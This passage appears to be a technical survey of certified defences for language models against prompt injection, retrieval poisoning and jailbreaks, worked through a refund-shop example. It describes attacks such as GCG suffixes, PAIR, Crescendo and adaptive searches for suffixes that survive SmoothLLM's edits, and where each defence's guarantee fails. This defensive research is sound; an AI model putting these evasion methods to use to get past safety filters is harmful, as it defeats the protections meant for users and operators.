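### From chains to a certified radius

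To certify "no" for one email, the shop would proceed as follows:

1. Choose the masking rate β, the threshold τ and the answer to certify. If the leading answer isn't obvious, find it with a separate pilot batch.
2. For each chain, draw fresh masks for the email. The shop's own rules can stay visible, because the customer can't edit them.
3. Run one chain on the masked prompt and have a judge, meaning a function that turns free text into a label, extract "yes" or "no".
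4. Count the "no" answers and compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A.
5. Put that bound into the formula for the radius, and abstain if it is below τ.

The shop runs this on the email it receives, which the customer may already have edited. A radius of two means that replacing up to two tokens in that email would not change the majority answer. So if the customer changed two tokens of an honest email, the honest email would have led to the same answer.

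A judge can make mistakes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, work out a correction for models that read an image together with a text prompt. Their judge labels responses as harmful or harmless, matches them to a robot's list of commands, or groups answers that mean the same thing. They add noise only to the image and call the choice of noise for text an open problem, but the correction doesn't depend on the type of noise. If the judge swaps two labels with probability ε, whichever label is right, and the true probability of an answer is p, the judge reports it with probability q = ε + p(1 − 2ε). Solving for p gives

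p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.97 and ε = 0.02, p is about 0.99, which is higher than q because random errors move the count towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that if q is above one half, a defender who knows only that ε is below one half can safely use q in place of p. This assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. If the shop knows only that its judge mislabels at most 2% of outputs, it can't rule out that every error turned a "yes" into a "no", and the safe value is 0.95. It is simpler to certify the judge's label, since that is what the shop acts on. The certificate then holds whether or not the judge read the chain correctly.

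### Why each chain needs its own noise

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes independent votes, so each chain needs its own randomly masked copy of the email. Running many chains on one copy often takes less computation, because systems can reuse the work of reading the prompt, but those chains would all be missing the same text.

Suppose the model always says "no" on 90% of the masked versions of an email and always says "yes" on the other 10%, so p_A is 0.9. If the shop masks the email once and runs a thousand chains, it has a 90% chance of seeing a thousand "no" answers. It would then conclude, supposedly with 99% confidence, that p_A is at least 0.995. With ten masked copies and a hundred chains on each, it would still reach this false conclusion 35% of the time.

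Several chains can share a masked copy if the shop counts the whole group as one vote. Let f(z) be the probability that a majority of 11 chains on z end in "no". If every masked email leads to "no" with probability 0.9 per chain, single chains give p_A = 0.9 and groups of 11 give p_A = 0.9997. Repeated sampling can therefore strengthen the certificate when chains on the same masked email disagree by chance, but it takes 11 times as much computation. If 10% of the masked emails reliably lead to "yes", p_A stays at 0.9 however large the groups are. Grouping also lowers the probability of "no" on masked emails where a single chain is slightly more likely to end in "yes".

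### What a majority certificate demands

Suppose the shop samples 459 chains and gets no "yes", which shows with 99% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. To keep "no" in the majority under attack, it needs β^d to exceed 1 − 0.99 + 0.5 = 0.51. If it acts on only 11 chains and wants a "no" majority at least 92% of the time, the 0.5 in that sum rises to 0.7, so β^d must be at least 0.71.

| Tokens changed | Masking rate for τ = 0.5 | Tokens left visible out of 200 | Masking rate for τ = 0.7 |
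|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 98 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 57 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 25 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 13 | 0.97 |

To certify five changed tokens, the shop has to hide about seven words in eight, and the model must still answer "no" 99% of the time from what remains. Even with p_A = 1, β^d must be at least one half, which requires a masking rate of at least 0.5 for one changed token and 0.87 for five. A better model doesn't lower these minimum rates, but it can keep p_A high when little text is left, which allows a larger radius. At a masking rate of 0.875, the radius is five if p_A is 0.99 and three if it is 0.90.

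How much p_A falls as words are hidden depends on the answer. A model that refuses whenever it can't find a valid claim will keep answering "no", so "no" is easy to certify. But it will also refuse honest customers whose reasons are hidden. At β = 1 every email it receives is blank, so its answer is perfectly robust but useless. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between smoothness and utility, and it is worst for prompts whose meaning depends on a few words.

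Images need far less noise because an attacker can change a pixel slightly, which barely changes the distribution of noisy images. With two classes and p_A = 0.6, Gaussian noise still certifies changes of up to a quarter of its standard deviation. In text, any change to a token produces a different token, and only a mask can hide the difference. At the same p_A, the shop would have to mask 90% of the email to certify a single changed token.

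Chen and colleagues say that their framework covers a model's full output, including its chain of thought, if a judge scores that output. But they say they may be unable to derive a practical bound for this use, and they certify only safety detectors, which decide whether a prompt is harmful. At the masking rates in their main experiments, 10% and 25%, a majority certificate is impossible for even one changed token. Their detector therefore flags a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 noised copies looks harmful, which works only if copies of harmless prompts almost never look harmful. The shop could similarly refuse a refund whenever a comparably tiny share of chains ends in "no". Honest customers would then get refunds only if almost every chain ended in "yes", even though the chains start from emails with missing words.

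### Why a better proof needs more information

Chen and colleagues show that their bound for functions with values between 0 and 1 is black-box tight, which means that no calculation from the same votes can give a better guarantee if p_A is all the defender knows about the model. For any p_A, one can construct a model that has this value on the original prompt and falls exactly to the bound under attack.

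With p_A = 0.99, β = 0.9 and five replaced tokens, the masks cover all five positions 59% of the time, and the bound is 0.58. Suppose a model outputs "no" whenever one of the five original words is visible, "yes" whenever one of the attacker's words is visible, and "no" 98% of the time when all five positions are masked. On the original email it outputs "no" 99% of the time, just like the shop's model, so running more chains on that email could not distinguish the two. On the edited email it outputs "no" 58% of the time, which matches the bound.

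Few real models would give in whenever even one of the attacker's words shows through, so the true probability under attack is probably higher than 0.58. To prove this, the defender needs further evidence that rules out such models. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the smoothed score at several reference prompts and requiring every candidate f′ to match all of the results. The shop might, for example, sample chains on a few variants of the email. Finding the worst case then means solving a linear program with several constraints. The simple greedy solution may no longer work, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

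With masking, how much this can help depends on the reference prompts. If none of them contains the attacker's words, neither do their masked copies, so the measurements don't show how the model reacts to those words. The worst candidate can still output "yes" whenever one of them is visible. Even complete knowledge of the model's behaviour on all the reference prompts therefore couldn't raise the guarantee above β^d. In the example, the guarantee would rise from 0.58 to 0.59. The gain can be larger when p_A is low, but to get past β^d the shop would have to include the attacker's words in its reference prompts, and it doesn't know what they will be.

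Chen and colleagues also suggest a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. This would apply to words the shop has never tested. But the shop would have to prove the limit from the model's weights, and known limits for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Smoothing became popular because it avoids this analysis, which Cohen and colleagues thought computationally infeasible for large networks.

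## The view that the input should be divided among the votes

Masking has such large drawbacks because any chain may receive the attacker's words. If each chain instead receives a separate part of the input, most chains never receive those words, and counting the votes gives a guarantee. This works best when the input comes in pieces from different sources.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund, saying the maker has recalled their kettle. The shop's model searches the web and finds ten pages, one or two of which the customer may have written. A model that reads all ten together is easy to mislead. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) altered passages that a small Llama model had retrieved as evidence, and the share of fooled answers rose from 0.4% with none altered to 35.7% with one and 72.0% with three. Adding clean sources does not solve the problem by itself. In *Architecture Matters* (2026),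 one poisoned document among about 2,600 clean passages still misled the most robust system tested on roughly a quarter of answerable questions.

### Counting votes

Instead, the shop can run ten chains and show each a different page. If seven answer "no recall" and three answer "recall", the margin is four votes. A customer who controls k of the pages can change at most k votes. Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by two, so the winner stands whenever its margin is more than 2k.

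Here the margin is four. With k = 1, the worst case is 6 to 4, and "no recall" still wins. With k = 2, the worst case is a 5 to 5 tie, so the certified radius is one page. The shop doesn't need to know which page is suspect. If the customer wrote one of the ten pages, replacing it with any honest page would not have changed the winner.

The bound holds for any model, whatever the customer puts on the page and however long it is. With a prompt-noise certificate, by contrast, every changed token weakens the guarantee. But a customer who could change one word on every page might change all ten votes.

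The idea comes from research on poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into separate parts, trained one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. Adding or removing a training example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. They certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if its conjecture about the limits of all learners is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

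Levine and Feizi assigned each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding an example can't move others to different parts. The shop needs a similar rule, because if it grouped neighbouring search results in pairs, one new page at the top would shift every page below it and could change every pair.

### RobustRAG

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages relevant to a question and a language model uses them to answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the counting idea to such systems in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their defence, RobustRAG, retrieves ten passages by default and has the model answer from each one separately. The attacker knows everything about the system and can insert a limited number of passages, with any content and at any rank. Each inserted passage pushes a genuine one off the bottom of the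 list.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Xiang and colleagues calculate its certificate from the clean passages that remain after the attack. An attacker who inserts one passage can add only one vote to the nine from clean passages, so the winner needs a lead of more than one among those nine. The shop needs a lead of more than two because it sees all ten votes and can't tell which came from clean passages.

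Free-text answers are harder to count, since "the lid" and "a loose lid" are the same answer in different words. One solution is to count keywords. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each word at most once per answer and keeps those that enough answers share. The model then answers the question again using only these words.

Suppose the question is which part of the kettle was faulty, and all ten passages produce an answer. With the settings used for short answers, a word stays if it appears in at least two of them. "Lid", which appears in seven honest answers, always stays, while "cord", which appears only in the attacker's answer, always drops out. The attacker can affect only words that appear in exactly one honest answer, such as "hinge", by repeating them. To certify the result, the procedure runs the model on every combination of these borderline words, plus the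 words that are sure to stay. The certificate holds if every resulting answer is correct. With more than 15 borderline words, there would be over 32,768 combinations, and the procedure stops without certifying the result.

For longer texts, RobustRAG can combine the passages at every token. The model computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds them up. An inserted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG chooses the top token. Otherwise it uses the model's choice without any passages, which the attacker can't influence.

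The certification procedure traces every text that the attacker could make the model produce. With η = 4 and one inserted passage, decoding always selects the leading token if its lead among the honest passages is above 5, and always selects the token chosen without passages if the lead is 3 or less. Between these values, the attacker may decide which token is selected, so the procedure follows both branches. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, so the lead must exceed 1 at every token.

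They measured how often RobustRAG answers correctly whatever the inserted passage contains. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with one inserted passage out of ten, using voting for multiple choice and keywords for the rest:

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
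| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

These certificates establish that the winning answer is correct and would stay the same, because the researchers had reference answers. The shop has no reference answer for a new question, so it can certify only that the winner would stay the same.

Most correct multiple-choice answers can be certified, but only about half of the correct short answers can, so much of the loss seems to come from combining free text rather than from the attacker's single vote. Known attacks also do less damage than the certificates allow for. With Mistral-7B on short-answer RealtimeQA, certified accuracy was 38%, but accuracy under a prompt injection attack, which hides instructions in a retrieved passage, was 72%. Without a defence, the same attack cut accuracy to 5%.

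Isolation takes fairly little computation because each call reads only one passage. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. Putting several passages in each group tends to improve accuracy when there is no attack, but it leaves fewer votes and weakens the certificate.

### Adding random chains

Xiang and colleagues had the model choose the top-scoring token at every step, which makes the analysis deterministic. But the count also works for sampled chains if the shop fixes each chain's random numbers in advance. Replacing one page then changes one chain and leaves the other nine unchanged, so a 7 to 3 vote still withstands one changed page. This result applies only to the ten chains the shop drew, since another ten might split 6 to 4, which would not withstand even one changed page.

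To predict how often the vote will succeed, the shop needs to know how reliable its honest chains are. Suppose the customer controls two of the ten pages and each chain on an honest page is right with probability 0.9. A strict majority takes six correct votes. If both of the customer's chains are wrong, at least six of the eight honest chains must be right, which happens with probability

28 · 0.9⁶ · 0.1² + 8 · 0.9⁷ · 0.1 + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.96.

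The customer can't push the probability below this, because the calculation already assumes the worst about both pages. The shop can also run several chains on each page and count their majority as that page's single vote. The last column of the table shows this for 11 chains per page.

| Pages the customer controls | Honest chains right with probability 0.9 | Honest chains right with probability 0.7 | Probability 0.7, with 11 chains per page |
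|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 0.552 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.329 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.118 | 0.613 |

Running more chains per page therefore reduces the effect of bad luck, while dividing the input limits the customer to one vote per page, however many chains the shop runs.

The honest chains are independent because each reads a fixed page and draws its own random numbers. The customer may know what the honest pages contain but can't affect those draws. The shop still has to show that the 0.9 holds on each question. If the model is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%, the chains are independent on every question, but the majority is right on only 90% of them.

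### Successors to RobustRAG

Using keywords discards much of the text, and later systems are designed to keep more of it. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) have the model answer from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads the selected documents together and writes the final answer.

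If the checker never errs and honest documents are in the majority, the system selects exactly the honest ones. The honest documents all agree, so they form a consistent set. Any consistent set with a malicious document excludes every honest one, so it is smaller.

Shen and colleagues prove that even when the checker makes errors, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are malicious and the error rates are low enough. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, which is doubtful under attack because honest answers resemble each other, and a malicious answer that gets past the checker once will probably do so again. For example, when the correct answer is A, the checker rarely flags "A or B" as a contradiction. Shen and colleagues tested this attack on a version of their system, with the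 malicious document at the top of the list. The system selected that document for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% with an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final model usually picked A, which the proof does not guarantee.

In tests, ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG, especially on long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and a prompt injection in the top-ranked of ten documents, ReliabilityRAG scored 77.9 out of 100 on biographies and RobustRAG scored 60.4. On RealtimeQA, which has short answers, the scores were closer, at 70% and 68%. The gap was larger with Mistral-7B and four malicious documents out of ten, at about 52% to 26%. For that test, the researchers had replaced irrelevant documents with ones that contained the answer. All these figures are accuracies under particular attacks, not certified accuracies.

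For long lists, Shen and colleagues run 20 rounds and show the model two randomly drawn documents in each, with higher-ranked documents more likely to come up. If malicious documents carry 10% of the total weight, a round is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. A standard inequality then limits the chance that fewer than half the rounds are clean to

exp(−2 · 20 · (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.021.

This gives the system a 97.9% guarantee, provided it always succeeds when at least half the rounds are clean. As in this example, the top-ranked of 50 documents carried about 10% of the weight in the experiments. Yet this version selected a malicious document in that position for 61.4% of questions. Shen and colleagues point out that the system also filters out irrelevant documents, which were common, so the malicious one carried far more weight among those that remained. When the malicious document was at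 the bottom of the list, the system selected it for 0.8% of questions.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses overlapping groups instead. The system turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for a group of passages that lies close to most of the other groups. More than half the groups must be clean. If eight passages are divided into every possible group of three, one poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, a poisoning attack succeeded 1% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9% against RobustRAG, although RobustRAG was slightly more accurate. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

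But PRA-RAG's certificate only limits how far the combined embedding can move, and doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. In the same experiment, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Unrelated embeddings are 90 degrees apart, so the combined embedding could stay within that bound and still have a very different meaning.

### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

A majority vote requires most of the chains to be out of the attacker's reach, but one clean view of the input is enough if a single warning can stop an action. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, apply this single-warning rule to safety filters. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if any version looks harmful.

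The shop could apply the same rule to refunds. Suppose the model outputs "no" for an email, and the customer appends up to 20 tokens to get a "yes". The shop runs the model on the full email and on the 20 versions made by removing the last 1 to 20 tokens, and pays only if all 21 outputs are "yes". One of the 21 versions is the original email, so if a chain on that email outputs "no" with probability p, the attack fails with probability at least p, whatever the customer appended.

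Kumar and colleagues can therefore get the certified detection rate by measuring the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts that contain no attack. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task.

Checking more versions causes more false alarms, since each one gives the filter another chance to be wrong. If an honest customer's email leads to "yes" with probability 0.99 in every version, all 21 chains lead to "yes" only 81% of the time. Taking a majority of 11 chains for each version would nearly eliminate this problem, but it would require 231 chains. The majority vote wouldn't help a customer whose reason for the refund is in the last sentence, because some versions would lack that reason. In practice, with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the filters correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with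 DistilBERT, whose training data had included shortened safe prompts.

The number of shortened versions to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 200-token email, covering up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. Covering a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere takes about 3,800, and covering just three tokens scattered anywhere takes about 1.3 million. On the shorter prompts in the experiments, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds even with DistilBERT. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of attacks of a known type, but it provides no certificate, because the random selection may miss the original prompt. The guarantee also covers only added text, however many versions the shop checks. If the customer rewrites part of the email, the shortened versions may not include the original.

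### Inputs that do not divide

Some questions can only be answered by combining several passages. If a refund depends on a purchase date in one document and a warranty period in another, no chain that reads a single document can work out the answer. Having each chain read two documents doesn't solve this, because ten documents form 45 pairs and only one pair contains both facts. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions answerable from one passage, and suggest breaking harder ones into simpler questions. Each simpler question would then need its own certificate.

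Tan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require several passages. Without an attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 57% with Mistral-7B and 44% with Vicuna-7B, while an undefended system scored 55% with either model. Isolating the passages thus did less harm than one might expect, perhaps because the models could answer some questions from one passage or from memory. But with Mistral-7B, the poisoning attack succeeded against RobustRAG 24% of the time, compared with 9% on Natural Questions.

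*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that lets the model read all the passages together, then removes any that received unusually high attention, a rough measure of how much a passage influenced the answer. This improved accuracy by up to about 20% over other defences. It has no certificate, and attacks designed to evade the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time.

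Instructions are even harder to divide. "Refund the customer unless the item was used" becomes a different instruction without its last five words. If the shop cut a 200-token email into ten blocks, a 7 to 3 vote would withstand any change to one block, but the certificate would not cover two changed words in different blocks. Masking suits such scattered edits better. If the customer wrote the whole email, they control every block.

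A vote also protects only the final answer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that each model call in RobustRAG reads raw text that may be poisoned. If a chain could issue refunds itself, a single misled chain could pay out before the shop counted the votes. Cordon-MAS therefore converts the text into structured claims before any agent can act on it.

No way of counting votes helps when an attacker controls most of the sources. If the shop has no other way to check, it can't tell seven false pages and three true ones from the reverse. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls only a minority, and RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are malicious. In practice an attacker may need fewer pages, because many honest pages don't contain the answer. In the three question sets that Shen and colleagues examined, only 19% to 31% of retrieved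 documents contained the correct answer word for word. Ten search results may therefore supply only two or three useful votes, and a customer who has written three pages could outvote them. The shop could give all pages by the same owner a single vote, but only if it can tell who owns them.

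## The view that a guarantee may assume attacks are fragile

A customer who writes the whole email controls every block of it and can change more tokens than a practical masking rate would cover. Some researchers address this by assuming that the attack itself is fragile. Suppose the customer has found a string of odd characters that makes the refund model output "yes" when added to the end of an email. If the string works only when nearly every character is in place, the shop can break it by altering a few characters at random before the model reads the email.

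The idea comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. One well-known attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, usually gibberish, to append to the request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these suffixes are brittle. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters in each suffix could bring these rates below 1%.

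### SmoothLLM's formula

Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins. The model responds to every copy, and a judge labels each response as jailbroken or safe. If more than half are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise, including in a tie, it returns a safe one.

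If α is the probability that one altered copy gets a safe response, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

| α | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.95 | above 0.9999 |

As with any vote, extra copies eventually hurt if α is below one half. Two copies do well because the attack has to succeed on both. With 10% of characters replaced, two copies cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 98% to 14%.

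The difficulty is that the shop doesn't know α for an attack it hasn't seen. Robey and colleagues get it from an assumption. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Then α is simply the probability that the random edits change at least k characters of the suffix. If the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the defence edits M positions, the probability that exactly i edits land in the suffix is

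C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

Summing this over every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that match the original character.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Suppose k is 8. If the defence edits 10% of the prompt, about nine of the 16 edits land in the suffix, α is 0.78, and a vote over ten copies succeeds 99% of the time. If it edits 5%, all eight edits have to land in the suffix to break the attack, so α is 0.008 and the vote almost always fails. The guarantee is very sensitive to k, which nobody can determine by inspecting a prompt.

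In tests, using more than six copies with replaced characters kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both models. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in fluent prose, was about half as successful as before on Vicuna and GPT-4. The edits also make harmless prompts harder to read. Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when 5% of characters were edited in each of 20 copies.

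Robey and colleagues themselves call the assumption "simplifying". It is especially doubtful for a reasoning model that samples its chains of thought, because the same altered prompt may lead to a refusal in one chain and a harmful answer in another.

### Letting some altered copies succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability on GCG and PAIR prompts for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell quickly over the first few changed characters, then levelled off above zero. A curve of the form

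success rate after i changes ≈ a · e^(−b·i) + c

fitted the results well. The exponential part is what one would expect if an attack depends on a few critical characters and each random change has the same chance of hitting one. The constant c is the success rate that remains however many characters change.

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. This leaves room for luck in the model's sampling as well as in the edits. It gives the bound

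α ≥ (1 − ε) · (probability that at least k edits land in the suffix),

which treats every copy with fewer than k edits in the suffix as a win for the attacker.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants Llama 2 to withstand GCG at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. For scattered character replacements, the fitted curve is 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, which drops below 0.05 at six changes, so k = 6. If 24 edits are made to a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, at least six fall in the suffix 98% of the time, and α is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say ten copies are typically enough. By the formula, even two copies would give 99.5%, and ten more than 99.99%.

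Other settings are less favourable. When the defence instead replaces one continuous block of characters, the curve falls below 0.05 only after 28 changes and levels off at 0.043. A block covering 10% of the same prompt has only 24 characters, too few for a certificate at that ε. PAIR's success rate also falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off higher.

The very high figures for ten copies depend on applying the curve, which pools many suffixes, to a condition about a single suffix. A pooled rate of 0.05 could mean that 5% of suffixes survive every alteration. Extra copies don't help against those suffixes, and an attacker who found one would keep using it.

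### Repairing the text after disrupting it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. The system randomly edits characters or words in each copy, then rewrites the copy as normal text, for instance by correcting its spelling, translating or paraphrasing it. The repair makes the defence much less harmful to honest prompts. On an instruction-following test, Vicuna scored 38.1% undefended, 36.7% with the best version of this defence and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

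Their theorem says that the vote fails with probability at most F if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/F) / (2N)).

With ten copies and F = 0.05, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89, while the exact formula requires only about 0.70. The bound is therefore loose, but it is valid for any attack. Lin and colleagues make an assumption about attacks only when they turn the bound into a required amount of disruption. They assume that α starts at zero and grows at least in proportion to the percentage q of the prompt that the defence disrupts, so that α ≥ L · q. Enough disruption then always raises α above the threshold.

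Lin and colleagues call L a Lipschitz constant, which sets a maximum rate of change, but their assumption uses L as a minimum rate. For an attack that still works after any amount of disruption, L is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. They vary q and N in their experiments but don't report L for any attack.

The best version of the defence stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna. PAIR still succeeded on 20% of requests, down from 98%, and on 22% when it could adapt to the defence. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded on 38%, down from 80%. If every PAIR prompt had met the theorem's condition for F = 0.05, no more than about 5% should have succeeded, so at least about 16% of the prompts must have violated it. How fast α grows also depends on whether the disruption suits the attack. Replacing characters cut GCG's success from 95% to 3% but PAIR's only from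 98% to 72%. Substituting words cut PAIR's success further, to 50%, but GCG's only to 17%.

### Guarantees for a whole conversation

A jailbreak can also unfold over several messages. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start from the bound that if every turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does within the threat model, then all t turns stay safe with probability at least p^t. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. They prove that no better bound holds for every system, because in some systems each turn independently stays safe with probability exactly p.

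To do better, they assume conversations have structure. They represent the conversation so far as a point in an embedding space and group the points into regions called modes. A conversation may be safer while it stays in one mode than when it moves to another. If 17 turns within modes are each safe with probability 0.98 and three moves between modes are each safe with probability 0.7, the whole conversation is safe with probability at least 0.24. Using a worst case of 0.9 for every turn would give 0.12.

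Their other assumption is safety persistence. From any safe point, and against any allowed attacker, the next turn must stay safe and keep a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region, with probability at least b. This gives a bound of b^t, which Liu and colleagues present as an improvement when b is larger than p, but b can't be larger than p. Every turn that meets the persistence condition is safe, so p, the worst-case probability of safety, is at least b.

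The reported values for Llama 2 are nevertheless b = 0.79 and p = 0.78. This can happen because both are estimates. The estimate of b comes from 100 randomly chosen inputs per mode, while the definition concerns the worst input an attacker could choose. A confidence interval accounts for the small sample, but it still describes the average over random inputs rather than the minimum over all inputs.

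The reported bounds after five turns are 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Llama 2, and Llama 2's bound drops to 0.02 after 20 turns. Formally, the bounds cover only edits of up to five characters to a reference message at each turn. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack modelled on Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and Llama 2 in 55%, both above their bounds. But the attack followed fixed scripts, so a real Crescendo attacker, who can adapt to the model's replies, might do better.

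### What the assumption buys

As with masking, random edits to 10% of the characters can't certify a majority vote against even one changed character without an assumption about the attack. If we assume k-instability, the same edits can certify the vote against a 95-character suffix. Suffixes of that kind are a real threat, and SmoothLLM stops most of them.

A defender can also test an explicit assumption before deployment. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), who audited six defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*, argue that this is the practical advantage of a formal guarantee. A defence that comes only with good test results may depend on a condition nobody has written down. If the shop mostly worries about customers pasting in strings they found online, it can collect those strings, measure how often altered copies still work, and choose its settings accordingly.

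### Attacks that survive the edits

Pratap and colleagues then show how easily the condition can fail. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play stories, mostly from public sources, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. None of the prompts had been tuned against a defence. SmoothLLM barely changed the average success rate, which was 15.2% with the defence and 13.3% without it. A typo in every tenth character does not change the story. In the formula, α is zero if breaking an attack takes more changes than the defence makes to any copy.

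On the Phi-4 model, the attacks' success rate even rose with SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the typos disrupted the model's tendency to refuse more than they disrupted the attacks. Rewriting the prompts didn't help either. Attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time on average against a defence that votes over paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites, the kind of operation Lin and colleagues use for repair. A paraphrase that preserves a prompt's meaning won't remove an attack that relies only on that meaning.

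Even suffix attacks may be less fragile than the original tests suggest. Robey and colleagues reported near-zero success for an attack that finds suffixes by random search. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested SmoothLLM against an attack that combines suffixes of this kind with a hand-written prompt. The attack succeeded 68% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on GPT-4, but only 4% on GPT-3.5 and never on Llama 2. They note that attacks prepared against an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

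An attacker who knows about the defence can search directly for suffixes that still work when altered, by trying each candidate on ten altered copies and keeping those that work most often. This takes about ten times as many queries, which is a modest amount of extra work for a suffix that may work repeatedly. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, designed to attack a simplified model of their defence, and found it no stronger than the ordinary version. This result only weakly supports the assumption that attacks are fragile, because later attacks have often broken published defences.

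### Whether to call it a certificate

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes certified defences as ruling out a whole family of attacks, however the attacker finds them. It also warns that the word "guaranteed" can give users a false sense of security. SmoothLLM's proposition is arguably a valid proof about one such family, the set of all k-unstable suffixes. But whether a suffix is k-unstable depends on how the model reacts to it, and the shop cannot restrict the customer to k-unstable suffixes. A limit on edits concerns only the text, so anyone can count the edits, and the shop can sometimes enforce the limit, for example with a short form field.

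The guarantee with a fitted ε is closer to a bound on average error, like the one Li and Long compute for maths problems. If 300 suffixes from one attack program all fail after alteration, the shop can be 99% confident that at most 1.5% of that program's suffixes would survive the same test. This result doesn't cover a different program, or a customer who picks out the suffixes that survive, so "conditional estimate" would be a more accurate name than "certificate".

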